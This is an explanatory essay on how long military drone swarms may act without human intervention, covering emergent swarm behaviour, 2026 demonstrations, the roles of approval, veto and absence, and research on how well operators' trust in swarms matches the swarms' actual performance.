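# How long, and under what conditions, to let a military drone swarm act without human intervention

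## What a swarm is and what it means to leave one alone

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, usually small aircraft, that coordinate by exchanging information and reacting to one another. A person commands the group as a whole. Armed forces want swarms because the number of pilots no longer limits how many vehicles they can send. *A review of human swarm interaction* (Barca, 2026) cites one system in which one person supervised 174 ground and air vehicles.

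No operator (the person who launches, watches or commands the swarm during a mission) can steer 174 vehicles. Most of them move unwatched most of the time, and someone has to decide in advance how long that may last and what should end it early. A swarm's unsupervised interval is the time it acts with no human check or intervention. An intervention is any human act that changes what the swarm is doing, such as a new command, correction, veto or abort. The interval may cover hours of harmless patrolling or the last few seconds of an attack. Most of the dispute concerns engagements, meaning single uses of force against a target.

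### How local rules produce a group result

When each drone has its own pilot, the pilots coordinate by talking, and ten more drones need ten more pilots. In a swarm, the drones coordinate themselves. *Robot Swarms as Hybrid Systems* (2022) gives the usual academic definition, which is strict: the robots are autonomous, sense and communicate only over short distances, have no central controller or overall picture, and cooperate on a task. *How Intelligent is your Intelligent Robot?* (2017) compares this to an ant colony, which has no "brain" ant. Military swarms rarely fit the strict definition because an army wants an operator over them, and Barca notes that an operator probably brings in some centralisation and some view of the whole.

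Behaviour of the whole group that comes from interactions between its members, and that nobody wrote into any one of them, is emergent behaviour. Flocking is the standard example. An early model from computer graphics, which *A Minimalistic 3D Self-Organized UAV Flocking Approach for Desert Exploration* (2024) describes, used three rules: keep some distance from your neighbours, match their average heading, and stay near them. One rule is enough to show the effect. In a simulation from 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, had every particle move at constant speed and update its heading θ at each step by

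θ(t+1) = ⟨θ(t)⟩ + Δθ,

where ⟨θ(t)⟩ is the average heading of all particles within a fixed radius, itself included, and Δθ is a random error.

Suppose four drones fly in a row, each in contact only with the ones next to it, with starting headings of 0, 20, 40 and 80 degrees. Ignoring the random error, the headings are 10, 20, 47 and 60 after one step of averaging, and 15, 26, 42 and 53 after two. They converge until all four drones fly at about 34 degrees. That figure depends on the starting headings and on which drones are in contact; nobody entered it and no drone calculates it. If the two middle drones were out of contact from the start, every drone would still follow the same rule perfectly, but the group would split into one pair flying at 10 degrees and another at 60.

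The simulations by Vicsek and colleagues show the same thing on a larger scale. When 300 particles were packed closely and had little random error, nearly all ended up moving in one direction, which the rule did not specify. When the space was five times as wide, the same number of particles with the same error formed separate clusters heading different ways. Inspecting one member or its code would not reveal which outcome to expect.

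In *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025) flew ten quadcopters outdoors, each reacting to just two neighbours. Raising the setting for how strongly each drone aligned with those neighbours turned a loose cloud into a tight, aligned formation. The change was abrupt and occurred at values of 0.05 to 0.075 in simulation but 0.1 to 0.2 in the field, mostly, they think, because their simulated drone was too simple. Simulated groups of twenty also needed substantially stronger alignment than groups of ten to reach the same order. So, at least for this algorithm, a successful test with ten drones does not show how twenty will fly on the same settings. Near the transition, the swarm reacted most readily to disturbance: when an intruding drone approached, the group turned and spread out, then realigned within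 seconds. Its formation also fluctuated most there, so a commander who wants a responsive swarm has to accept a less steady formation.

A swarm on a real task also changes its behavior as it works. In a search, the robots may spread out, then some may gather round a find before the swarm returns home. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, model each switch as a probability. A robot's chance of changing phase in a short time is a learned rate multiplied by a trigger term between 0 and 1, which encodes local conditions such as detection of a target or worsening communications. The team tested this model on small laboratory robots and in simulation. An operator who looks away during the search may therefore look back to find the swarm doing something else, because of conditions that only a few robots had the data to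 detect.

### Swarms in 2026

In August 2026 Bloomberg published Katrina Manson's account of a demonstration by Auterion, a company that makes software and onboard computers for drones. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) retells it in Ukrainian. An operator on a farm in Maryland launched five small quadcopters, which formed a V. A working British tank from the Cold War stood at the far end of a cornfield. On a handheld screen, the operator enlarged the picture from the lead drone's camera and selected five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. He lifted a plastic cover and pressed one button, and from then on the drones flew themselves. Each stayed locked on its own patch and would have followed the tank if it had moved. They flew the last 200 metres and struck the tank's side one after another, carrying chalk instead of explosive.

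The company calls this a swarm, and one person did launch an attack by five drones. But little in the account after the button press depends on the drones acting as a group. Each drone tracked its own patch of the image, and the operator had already assigned the targets by hand. Compared with the flocking experiments, there was little emergent behavior to worry about. The hard part was keeping track of a target, which is also a problem for a single drone. Auterion (2026) announced in January that, in an earlier test with live warheads, one operator had used three drones to destroy three targets at a range in Florida. InternetUA adds that the targets were inflatable tanks.

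There is plenty of evidence from Ukraine, but it is hard to check because most of it comes from people who sell the systems. Fink and Westlake (2026), who develop such software, write in *NATO Drones* that products of the company Swarmer have supported more than 100,000 combat missions there since April 2024. They say the software works out which drone is best placed to continue the mission, while the operator confirms the target and decides whether to engage. *Drone Swarms Go to War* describes small groups running Swarmer's software in which the drones settle which one attacks first and when. Both accounts can be true if a person picks the target and the drones decide the order and timing of the attack. It is unclear how many of the 100,000 missions involved several drones coordinating rather than one drone with helpful software. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, told Bloomberg that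 drones with his company's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine, but according to InternetUA those drones act individually. A spokesman for the Ukrainian forces would not comment on Meier's figures. It is fair to conclude from these accounts that small groups of drones coordinate in Ukraine while a human confirms the target, but not that large swarms hunt by themselves.

The Pentagon runs a competition called Swarm Forge, with 27 selected companies, to develop drone swarms further. In a June 2026 trial, the drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacks on white Chevrolet pickups, which were civilian vehicles parked outside the designated area of operations. A defence official suspected that the recognition software had fallen back on earlier training with white Toyota Hiluxes in the desert. Human commanders refused the targets. This is one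 incident in an exercise, described by an unnamed official, but it shows a swarm making an error that people caught easily because they were there to review the proposed attacks.

Many more officers may soon make decisions of this kind routinely. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to combine buying drones and robots with using them in operations (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command does not exist yet. A memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working capability. A unified command of this type needs legislation from Congress. If Congress passes none, the secretary can delegate authority he already has, according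 to the memo.

### Approval, veto and absence

People oversee a swarm in one of three roles, which are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the person does nothing.

Under approval, the drones may search for targets, follow them and propose engagements, but they carry out each engagement only if a human approves it. The Finnish company Patria and the defence-software firm NestAI showed a swarm of this type, SWARMR, on 2 December 2026. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Patria's SWARMR Is a Software Bet, Not an Airframe* (2026), one operator directs a mix of scouting and striking drones, and a human approves every engagement.

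Under a veto, the operator watches the system and can stop it, but the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. The official US definition of an autonomous weapon system, quoted in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), expressly includes weapons with such an override, so long as they can select and engage targets without further input.

When the human is absent after launch, nothing that person does makes a difference. A Swedish strike drone reported in September 2026 is an example, though it flew alone. Downing (2026), in *Autonomous strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*, reports that it needed no human input and used no outside communications. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, adds that it relied on a map a human had drawn, so a human did contribute, but only before the flight.

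Military writers usually call these roles "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop", but they use the phrases loosely. The official who described the Swarm Forge trials placed the humans "on the loop", yet also said a commander confirms the choice of target, which sounds like approval. Hussein and Abbass (2018), in *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, use "out-of-the-loop" differently, to describe an operator who is at the screen but has had so little to do that they can no longer step in effectively.

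A single mission can pass through all three roles. Suppose a swarm goes out to look for a radar vehicle. During the search, the drones choose their own routes while the operator watches the map and occasionally redirects them, which is supervision with a veto. When one drone finds a vehicle, the operator studies the image and approves the strike. In the final approach the video breaks up, and for those seconds the human is absent. Military planners divide an attack into steps (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess), and Lundgren and Wood point out that autonomy can differ at each one. They consider a machine that tracks what a human has already identified much less troubling than one that finds the target itself, a difference that a single label for the whole mission or weapon would hide.

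The software, as well as the operator, can change the operator's role. Hussein and Abbass distinguish systems in which the human sets the level of autonomy, systems in which the software sets it, and mixed systems in which, for instance, the software takes over the choice when time is very short. Having the human set the level gives a busy person one more thing to manage. Leaving it to the software removes that work, but the software then determines how much control the human has.

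### Four reasons for an unsupervised interval

A swarm may go unsupervised for different reasons, even though every such interval looks the same from the outside, with the swarm acting and no one intervening. The trust required depends on the reason. Trust here means a person's expectation that the swarm will do what is wanted when failure would matter.

Sometimes the operator chooses to leave the swarm alone. The link works and there is time to look, but the operator judges that looking is unnecessary. We can then ask whether the swarm deserved that trust by comparing what the operator expected of it with its record at that task, in that terrain and weather, and over that length of time.

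Sometimes the radio link fails, and an enemy with a jammer may choose when and for how long. The operator cannot intervene during that time, so somebody has to trust the fallback behaviour, meaning what the drones do by themselves once contact is gone, before launch. The same person has to trust the information loaded into the drones because, as Fink and Westlake warn, there may be little chance to correct a weak intelligence picture once communications begin to fail. In SWARMR, for example, the drones keep coordinating when the ground link drops, but nobody can approve an engagement over a dead link, so they must either hold fire or act on an earlier approval. A slow link causes a milder problem. Barca notes that delay makes it hard for an operator to understand the swarm's current state, and a correction may then arrive after the situation has changed.

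In other cases the operator is busy with a second group of drones or a radio call, and whether one person can keep up depends on the workload. The swarm then runs unwatched without anyone having decided to trust it. The operator relies on the system to raise an alarm when it needs a person, and on that alarm getting through. Hussein and Abbass describe a computer model in which people intervene less as their trust rises. An overloaded operator also intervenes less, so researchers can't tell from a count of interventions whether an operator trusts the swarm or is overloaded.

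Finally, events may happen too fast for a person to react. Bloomberg's story gives no speed for the drones in Maryland, but at 20 metres a second the last 200 metres would take ten seconds, which might be enough for an alert operator to press an abort button. In a defence against incoming drones, or when two members of the swarm are about to collide, there may be only a second or two, too little time to use a veto even if the rules provide one. The operator's trust in the swarm then hardly matters compared with that of whoever tested the software and set its limits, perhaps months before.

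These causes can overlap. In Maryland the operator chose to press the button, and after that the speed of events left him little time to reconsider. Over a real battlefield, a jammer might also have cut the link in the same ten seconds. Distinguishing the causes still matters because they have different remedies. A second operator helps when the first is busy, and a radio that resists jamming keeps the link open, but neither does much about an attack that is over in two seconds.

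## What calibrated trust is

An operator who decides that a swarm needs no watching for the next ten minutes is predicting how it will perform. Trust is calibrated when such predictions match the swarm's actual performance in each task and condition. Cautious and confident operators can both be badly calibrated. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), a study of lay users of AI systems, also emphasizes whether people's trust matches what the system can do in the conditions they encounter, rather than how much they trust it overall.

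### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) gives a widely used definition of trust, drawn from research on managers and colleagues. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control them. This last condition fits an unsupervised interval well, since an operator may be unable to monitor or control a swarm behind a hill. Being vulnerable means having something to lose, so an operator who flies a swarm over an empty range with nothing at stake is not yet trusting it in this sense.

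Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing him bad news is predictable, but that doesn't make them more willing to bring it. Similarly, an operator who knows that a swarm always scatters in heavy rain should expect little of it in those conditions.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, adapted the idea to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their model, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to a behaviour, reliance. Other factors can intervene, so trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator may trust a swarm and intend to give it the search, but have no time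 to set the search up.

Others define trust as a willingness to hand over a task. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (Williams, Chapman and colleagues, 2025) does so for a person supervising a team of search robots. An expectation of how a swarm will perform is more useful than willingness for deciding how long to leave it alone, because someone can check the expectation against a record. If an operator expects the swarm to find eight vehicles in ten, a test can show whether she is right. Her willingness also depends on the stakes. She may let the drones photograph a village but refuse to let them fire there, even if her opinion of the recognition software is the same in both cases. Mayer and colleagues also separate trust from the stakes. In their model, a person compares their trust with the risk they see and acts only if the trust is greater.

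A swarm's trustworthiness is how well it actually performs a given task in given conditions. Lee and See list three kinds of information from which people judge it: what the machine does (performance), how it works (process), and why its designers built it (purpose). A record of past searches is evidence of performance. Process and purpose matter most where there is no record. An operator who knows that the drones coordinate only with near neighbours can expect trouble in a valley where rock blocks the radio, even if nobody has tested them in one. Emergent behaviour makes such inferences less reliable for swarms than for most machines.

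### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of Lee and See's three measures of how well trust fits a system's capabilities. It is the match between the level of trust and the level of capability. If a swarm finds 80% of the vehicles in open desert, an operator who expects it to find 80% is calibrated. One who expects 95% overtrusts it, and one who expects 50% undertrusts it.

Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. Suppose the swarm finds 90% of vehicles in desert, 70% in scrub and 50% in forest, and the operator expects 72%, 70% and 68%. Her average is right, but she undertrusts the swarm by 18 points in desert and overtrusts it by 18 in forest. A questionnaire about her overall trust in the swarm would miss both errors.

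Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. Trust has functional specificity when the operator distinguishes between the things a swarm does, for instance trusting it to hold formation but not to avoid power lines. It has temporal specificity when it changes with the situation. For example, a swarm of twenty drones loses eight, and the rest split into two groups that have no contact with each other. An operator whose trust has high temporal specificity lowers her expectations at the split, while one whose trust has low temporal specificity keeps the opinion he formed at the briefing, which was accurate only for the original swarm.

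Temporal specificity is the hardest of these to achieve during an unsupervised interval, because the operator receives little new information for updating their trust. Whoever sets the interval has to anticipate the likely changes.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two behaviours that poorly calibrated trust tends to produce: misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it or using it too little. Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues apply the distinction to swarms in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions, Reliance Intentions*. An operator with too little trust may abort a mission early, and one with too much may fail to abandon a swarm when they should. Trust and reliance still need to be measured separately. In their experiment, which had only 23 participants, ratings of the swarm's trustworthiness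 had almost no correlation with how long people waited before redirecting it.

Misuse has killed military personnel. On 2 April 2003, a US Patriot missile-defence system in central Iraq classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion command ordered the launchers to ready. The system was in automatic engagement mode, so it fired a few seconds later, destroying the aircraft and killing the pilot. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) reports that investigators partly attributed the shootdown to "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". The operators had too little training in telling friendly aircraft from hostile aircraft and missiles, and Army air defence culture at the time encouraged overtrust.

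Trust was probably not the only fault, since an order to get ready also worked as permission to fire. Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for its effect on human performance. The Patriot's operators may have been subjected to some abuse in this sense.

Misuse can also unfold slowly. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground, although nobody had decided to leave the navigation unsupervised for that long.

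Disuse of automation causes fewer crashes, so it is easier to overlook. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes experiments in which students looked at about 200 pictures of terrain for three quarters of a second each and decided whether a camouflaged soldier was there. After each answer, they saw the verdict of an automated detector. At the end, they could earn canteen coupons for correct answers in ten of the trials, and chose whether their own answers or the detector's would count. Of those who had learned that the detector was far better than they were, 81% still chose their own. Only coupons were at stake for the students, but the report also mentions interviews with Gulf War soldiers who had turned off their automated systems.

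Disuse can defeat the purpose of having a swarm. Hussein and Abbass cite simulated foraging missions in which even simple swarms, acting entirely on their own, outperformed human operators who controlled the swarms' low-level actions. The same research found that people were better at adapting to unstructured environments, so less intervention is not always better.

### When to leave the swarm alone

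Both terms imply that the operator failed to make the right choice. By the standard Dzindolet and colleagues use, a rational person relies on an automated aid when that brings the larger gain or the smaller loss, and otherwise ignores it. An operator following this rule would leave a swarm alone when its expected result, including failures, is better than the expected result with intervention.

Say the swarm succeeds with probability *p* if left alone and *q* if the operator intervenes. Success is worth *G*, failure costs *L*, and intervening costs *c* in time, battery and attention. The operator should leave the swarm alone when

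pG − (1 − p)L > qG − (1 − q)L − c,

which simplifies to

(q − p)(G + L) < c.

The swarm should be left to act alone only if the operator's advantage over it, multiplied by the stakes, is smaller than the loss caused by intervening.

For example, a swarm might be searching for a radar vehicle. Finding it earns 100 points and missing it loses 50. The swarm succeeds 80% of the time on its own. An operator who redirects it can raise that to 85%, but the delay subtracts 10 points.

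Left alone: 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 50 = 70

With intervention: 0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 50 − 10 = 67.5

The operator is better at the search than the swarm, but she should still let the swarm act on its own. She should step in if redirecting it meant losing less than 7.5 points.

Now suppose thick smoke cuts the swarm's chance to 40%. The operator sees only a delayed picture, and if she steers by it, the chance drops to 30%.

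Left alone: 0.40 × 100 − 0.60 × 50 = 10

With intervention: 0.30 × 100 − 0.70 × 50 − 10 = −15

If the operator recalls the drones, she will certainly miss the radar, a loss of 50. Her best choice is to rely on the swarm, even though it fails more often than it succeeds and her trust in it should stay low, at 40%. When a poor swarm is the best option available, an operator who takes over merely because it is poor makes matters worse.

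High stakes can reverse the answer. Suppose the swarm now identifies vehicles and attacks them, and 98% of the vehicles it picks are military. A correct strike gains 100 points, a strike on a civilian vehicle loses 10,000, and letting a military vehicle escape scores zero. An operator who reviews each target catches 90% of the mistakes, but the delay lets 20% of the military vehicles escape.

Left alone: 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 10,000 = −102

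With review: 0.98 × 0.80 × 100 − 0.002 × 10,000 = 58.4

The operator should review every target, even though the swarm is right 49 times in 50. If there is no time for a review, she should call the attack off, because that scores zero, while attacking without review scores −102. With these figures, review is worthwhile once a wrong strike counts about eleven times as heavily as a right one.

These examples also show why a single standard of "well enough calibrated" for all missions makes little sense. In the search, an operator who thinks the swarm succeeds 90% of the time, when it actually succeeds 80% of the time, still makes the right choice. In the attack, suppose she believes that 99.9% of the chosen vehicles are military. She then values leaving the swarm alone at 89.9 points and review at 78.9, so she lets it fire. Her estimate is less than two percentage points too high, but the decision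 loses her about 160 points per attack.

The probabilities depend on where the swarm is. *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, an expected-value analysis of whether a person or a machine should detect failures, uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the gains and losses involved, and the base rate, which is how often failures occur. The base rate matters just as much in identifying targets. Imagine software that flags 95% of military vehicles and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. Where 72% of the traffic is military, about 98% of the flagged vehicles are military. In a town where only 5% of the traffic is military, the proportion drops to half. An operator who still expects 98% in the town is badly overtrusting the same software. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse of automation to neglect of the base rate. Designers set an alarm without considering how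 rare the danger is, most of the alarms turn out to be false, and people stop heeding them.

The rule is simple to state but easy to misapply. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) points out that operators may not notice they have an alternative, or may misjudge the value of either option. The values are also hard to defend, because no test can establish that a civilian vehicle is worth 10,000 points. Rules of engagement may forbid a strike regardless of the total. Finally, *p* may fall the longer the swarm runs, which can turn the rule into a time limit.

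### Luck, jamming and uneven ability

Suppose an operator expects a swarm to find nine in ten vehicles because she likes the manufacturer, and in that terrain it happens to find nine in ten. Her trust matches the swarm's trustworthiness. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) gives a stricter condition from automation research, under which trust is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness *causes* it. Her trust fails that test because it comes from liking the manufacturer. A single mission would not distinguish her from an operator who had studied the swarm's record, but a change of conditions would. If the swarm finds only five in ten vehicles in forest and she still expects nine, the earlier match was luck. This is a good reason to require a match across many tasks and conditions before calling anyone's trust calibrated, since luck rarely produces one.

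*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which people rely appropriately only if they can tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. By this standard, someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system is merely complying, however good the results. The standard conflicts with the decision rule. Suppose 90% of a swarm's proposals are right, the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the operator cannot tell from the video which proposals are wrong. She makes the correct decision 90% of the time if she accepts them all, but only 82% of the time if she rejects one in ten at random to show her independence.

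*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) largely removes the conflict. It defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the recommendation. It separates the loss caused by following too often or too seldom from the loss caused by failing to tell good recommendations from bad ones. The operator may follow the swarm as often as someone with her skill should, but because she cannot read the video, she misses mistakes that a trained analyst could spot in it. In that case, training in image analysis would help her, while a warning about overtrust might make her results worse.

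The jammed operator is the opposite case. He thinks the swarm is bad at its task, but when jamming cuts the link, it carries on without him. He then relies on it completely while trusting it very little. Mayer and colleagues note that a lack of alternatives can make people cooperate with those they do not trust. His low opinion of the swarm may be perfectly calibrated, and he is not misusing it, because he has no choice about relying on it during the jamming. If whoever launched the swarm expected jamming and had a better option, launching it was misuse.

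A swarm that searches very well but identifies badly has no single level of trustworthiness. Mayer and colleagues say the question "Do you trust them?" must be completed with "trust them to do what?" Suppose the swarm finds 95% of the vehicles in an area and labels 70% of them correctly. An operator who averages these figures and trusts the swarm about 82% overall undertrusts the search and overtrusts the labels. She may then waste effort checking search routes and accept identifications that needed a second look. It makes sense to let the drones search unsupervised and have a person review every label.

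Improving the search also increases the number of mistakes if nobody reviews the labels. Out of 100 vehicles, this swarm finds 95 and mislabels about 28, while a worse searcher that found only 40 would mislabel 12. A commander impressed by the search results might therefore extend the swarm's freedom at the wrong point.

### Whether "trust" is the right word

Some definitions of trust seem to rule out machines. Lee and See quote one from 1967 that describes trust as an expectation that someone's word or promise can be relied upon, and another from 1983 that describes it as an expectation that others have moral obligations to put our interests above their own. A drone makes no promises and has no moral obligations. Mayer and colleagues limit their definition to parties whom people see as acting with volition. In their example, a farmer who plants crops and hopes for rain takes a risk on the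 weather but does not trust it, because there is no other party to be vulnerable to.

On this view, an operator who "trusts" a swarm is like the farmer, and the word brings in ideas that do not apply. For example, Hamdan and colleagues used a questionnaire to ask participants how far they agreed that the swarm "had my best interests in mind". Participants can choose an answer, but it is hard to say what a true one would be. Konaev and colleagues describe an American ambition to make intelligent machines "trusted partners" of soldiers. A soldier who takes that phrase literally may credit a machine with a loyalty it cannot have.

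The reply is that calibration needs only an expectation, a record to compare it with, and a decision about whether to step in. Replacing "trust" with "expected success rate" throughout the radar example changes none of the numbers. The farmer can be well or badly calibrated about rain, too. Lee and See also quote a definition of trust that involves no promise, the expectation of "technically competent role performance", which is close to what an operator wants from a swarm.

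For deciding how long a swarm may run, it is enough that reliance follows the evidence, and an operator who objects to the word "trust" can drop it. The objection still matters for blame, because a swarm cannot break a promise, while the company that described its abilities and the officer who certified it for a kind of terrain where nobody had tested it both can. After a wrong strike, "We trusted the system" is a poor excuse if it hides the fact that somebody trusted those people, or should have checked what they said.

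## What makes people trust a swarm too much or too little

An operator may learn a swarm's record at the briefing, but during the mission she has to adjust her expectations to what she sees on a screen. She can see where the robots are and how they are moving, but it is harder to see whether they are succeeding, and this difficulty leads to many errors of trust.

### Judging a swarm by its looks

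Nam, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, put 20 people in charge of 32 simulated robots. The participants came from two universities in Pittsburgh, were 24 years old on average and had never controlled a swarm. They did three five-minute trials under each of three kinds of control, and in each trial they searched an area 200 metres square for 100 hidden targets.

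Under manual control, the participant set the swarm's heading by dragging a line across the screen. Under autonomous control, a search algorithm chose the headings and the participant could only watch. Under shared control, either could steer. When the swarm found too few targets, the software raised an alert, then recommended a change of control. It made the change itself after a ten-second countdown, but the participant could reverse it.

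Participants rated their trust on a slider from −10 to +10 at least every 30 seconds. The last column of the table gives the correlation between these ratings and the swarm's current performance. A value of 1 would mean the two rose and fell together, and 0 would mean they had no linear relation.

| Control | Targets found | Average trust | Correlation of trust with performance |
|---|---|---|---|
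| Manual | 74.3 | 5.1 | −0.08 |
| Shared | 66.4 | 4.0 | −0.01 |
| Autonomous | 55.6 | 2.6 | 0.14 |

Participants trusted the swarm most when they steered it manually, which was also when it found the most targets. This may not show good calibration, because part of that success was their own. Nam and colleagues think people trusted the autonomous swarm less because it left them out of the decisions. Within a trial, trust barely followed results. The correlation was highest, at 0.27, when the algorithm steered under shared control, and even that leaves more than 90% of the variation in trust unexplained. When the participant steered under shared control, the correlation was 0.12 and not statistically significant.

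An earlier experiment by the same team suggests that people were instead looking at the swarm's appearance, meaning how well the robots' headings agreed and how thinly they were spread. *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2017) found that ratings were most closely related to appearance. *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020) reached the same conclusion but reused the 2018 experiment, so it is not an independent confirmation.

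The swarm patterns that prompted people to intervene also varied. In the 2018 manual trials, participants tended to correct the swarm when its headings were more scattered and the group more compact than usual. Under shared control, they tended to do so when the headings were more aligned and the group more spread out. Nam and colleagues suspect that the shared-control participants were steering against the search algorithm, which scattered the headings.

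Performance in a search is hard to judge partly because operators don't know how many targets there were to find. The participants saw only a running count of targets found. Three finds in a minute is excellent if the swarm has crossed ground with three targets, but poor if there were twelve. The swarm also responds indirectly to commands. A command changes the headings of a few leaders, and the change spreads from neighbour to neighbour. By the time the group has settled, it may be over different ground. The operator then can't easily tell whether her command, the swarm's own rules or the terrain produced the result.

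A more recent experiment seems to contradict the finding about appearance. *Towards Understanding the Impact of Swarm Motion on Human Trust* (2025) describes 20 trials in which novices used a cloakroom run by robots, which moved either in a grid-like pattern or in a looser, adaptive one. The pattern affected how predictable people found the swarm, but the conclusion was that performance and reliability drove trust. Because the robots performed equally well in both patterns, the experiment was a fair test of motion but provides only weak evidence about the effect of performance. The difference in tasks could explain the conflict between the findings. A cloakroom customer can see whether the service works, while the supervisor of a search can't see what the robots have missed. Many military tasks are more like the search.

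In Nam and colleagues' shared-control trials, participants almost never changed who was steering unless a software alert had recommended it. Trust did play a part, averaging 1.9 when participants made the change themselves and 4.0 when the software made it. But whoever set the threshold for the alert largely decided when participants reconsidered who should steer.

### One bad drone, or a bad swarm

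Swarms routinely lose drones, so it matters how operators interpret those losses. According to system-wide trust theory, people tend to trust or distrust a group of devices as a unit, so one faulty device also lowers their trust in the working ones. Psychologists call this the pull-down effect.

In a 2020 experiment by August Capiola and others, people watched recordings of swarms that had lost different shares of their robots. The more robots a swarm had lost, the less people intended to rely on it. But these people couldn't control the swarm and gained nothing if it succeeded. Hamdan and colleagues therefore let their 23 participants steer and paid them ten cents for each target found. One minute into a three-minute search, between 5% and 50% of the 256 simulated robots failed. After that, each participant could change the swarm's heading once, at any time.

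This time the losses had no statistically significant effect. Trustworthiness ratings fell from 3.7 out of 5 after a 5% loss to 3.1 after a 50% loss. The average wait before intervening fell from 33 seconds to 14, although it was longer after a 25% loss than after a 10% loss. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and Hamdan and colleagues say the sample was too small, so the result is weak evidence that losses don't matter.

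*The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, 2024) reports a later online experiment by the same team. It controlled for the number of targets the swarm found, and people still intended to rely on the swarm less as more robots failed. They also thought a more degraded swarm was worse at staying together, avoiding obstacles and exploring efficiently, and that it found fewer targets. This is stronger evidence for system-wide trust than the 2021 result is against it, but it measures intentions rather than behavior. Neither experiment shows that losing robots changes when an operator actually steps in.

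The lower trust is sometimes justified. If a swarm of 256 robots loses 60 and still finds just as many targets, an operator who expects it to find fewer in the next minute trusts it too little. But if she is deciding whether to leave it alone for an hour, the losses are a good reason for caution, because the swarm has fewer spares. Capiola and colleagues recommend displays that show both performance and system health, so that people neither abandon a swarm that still works nor put too much trust in one that is doing badly.

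Fighter pilots seem to be better at keeping one drone's faults separate from another's. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment led by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory. Thirteen serving and retired pilots, with experience of aircraft such as the F-16 and F-35, each flew six missions in a cockpit simulator. On each mission they watched four drones for errors, reported anything odd and chose one drone to strike a ground target. Four of the missions included an unreliable drone. This did not significantly lower the pilots' trust in the reliable ones, although dealing with the unreliable drone was more work. Giving the drones different names and suggesting that their capabilities differed had no significant effect.

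With only 13 pilots, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, and Lyons told Dolan that it needs replication. Expertise may explain why the results differ from Capiola's, but so may the task. The pilots had to pick the best of four separate aircraft, so they had both the means and a motive to tell them apart, unlike an operator watching 256 identical dots.

Faults also spread through a swarm, which they need not do among four independent aircraft. Pang and Liu (2020), in *Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System*, start from a model in which each drone averages its speed and heading with those of its neighbours, the same averaging that produces flocking. Suppose six drones, all in contact, are flying at 5 metres a second when a failing motor limits one of them to 2. If nothing else corrects their speed, the five healthy drones slow to 4.5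 metres a second after one round of averaging, 4.1 after two and 3.7 after three. An operator who lowers her expectations of all six because of one bad motor is right in this case. Whether the pull-down effect is an error depends on how the drones are coupled, so the operator needs to know this before launch.

### Reliable swarms and careless supervisors

A swarm's good record can make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *Trust Mediating Reliability–Reliance Relationship in Supervisory Control of Human–Swarm Interactions* (Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass, 2020), 32 people supervised a swarm of drones that looked for targets and recommended whether to collect each one. The researchers varied how often the recommendations were right. When the swarm was more reliable, people trusted it more and followed it more often. The statistical analysis indicated that they followed it more partly because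 they trusted it more. People also accepted more good recommendations but rejected fewer bad ones.

An operator who relaxes when a swarm improves can lose part of the benefit, as some invented figures show. Say a swarm makes 30 bad recommendations in 100 and its operator catches half of them, so 15 get through. An improved version makes only 10, but the operator has relaxed and catches two, so eight get through. Had she stayed as alert as before, only five would have got through. A test of the software alone would show errors falling by two thirds, while the number that get past the operator falls by just under half.

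The experiment by Hamdan and colleagues showed no such link between trust and reliance. The measures of reliance are probably part of the reason. Accepting a recommendation is a fairly direct sign of reliance, whereas a participant who delays before changing course may trust the swarm, be confused, or be waiting to see where the survivors go.

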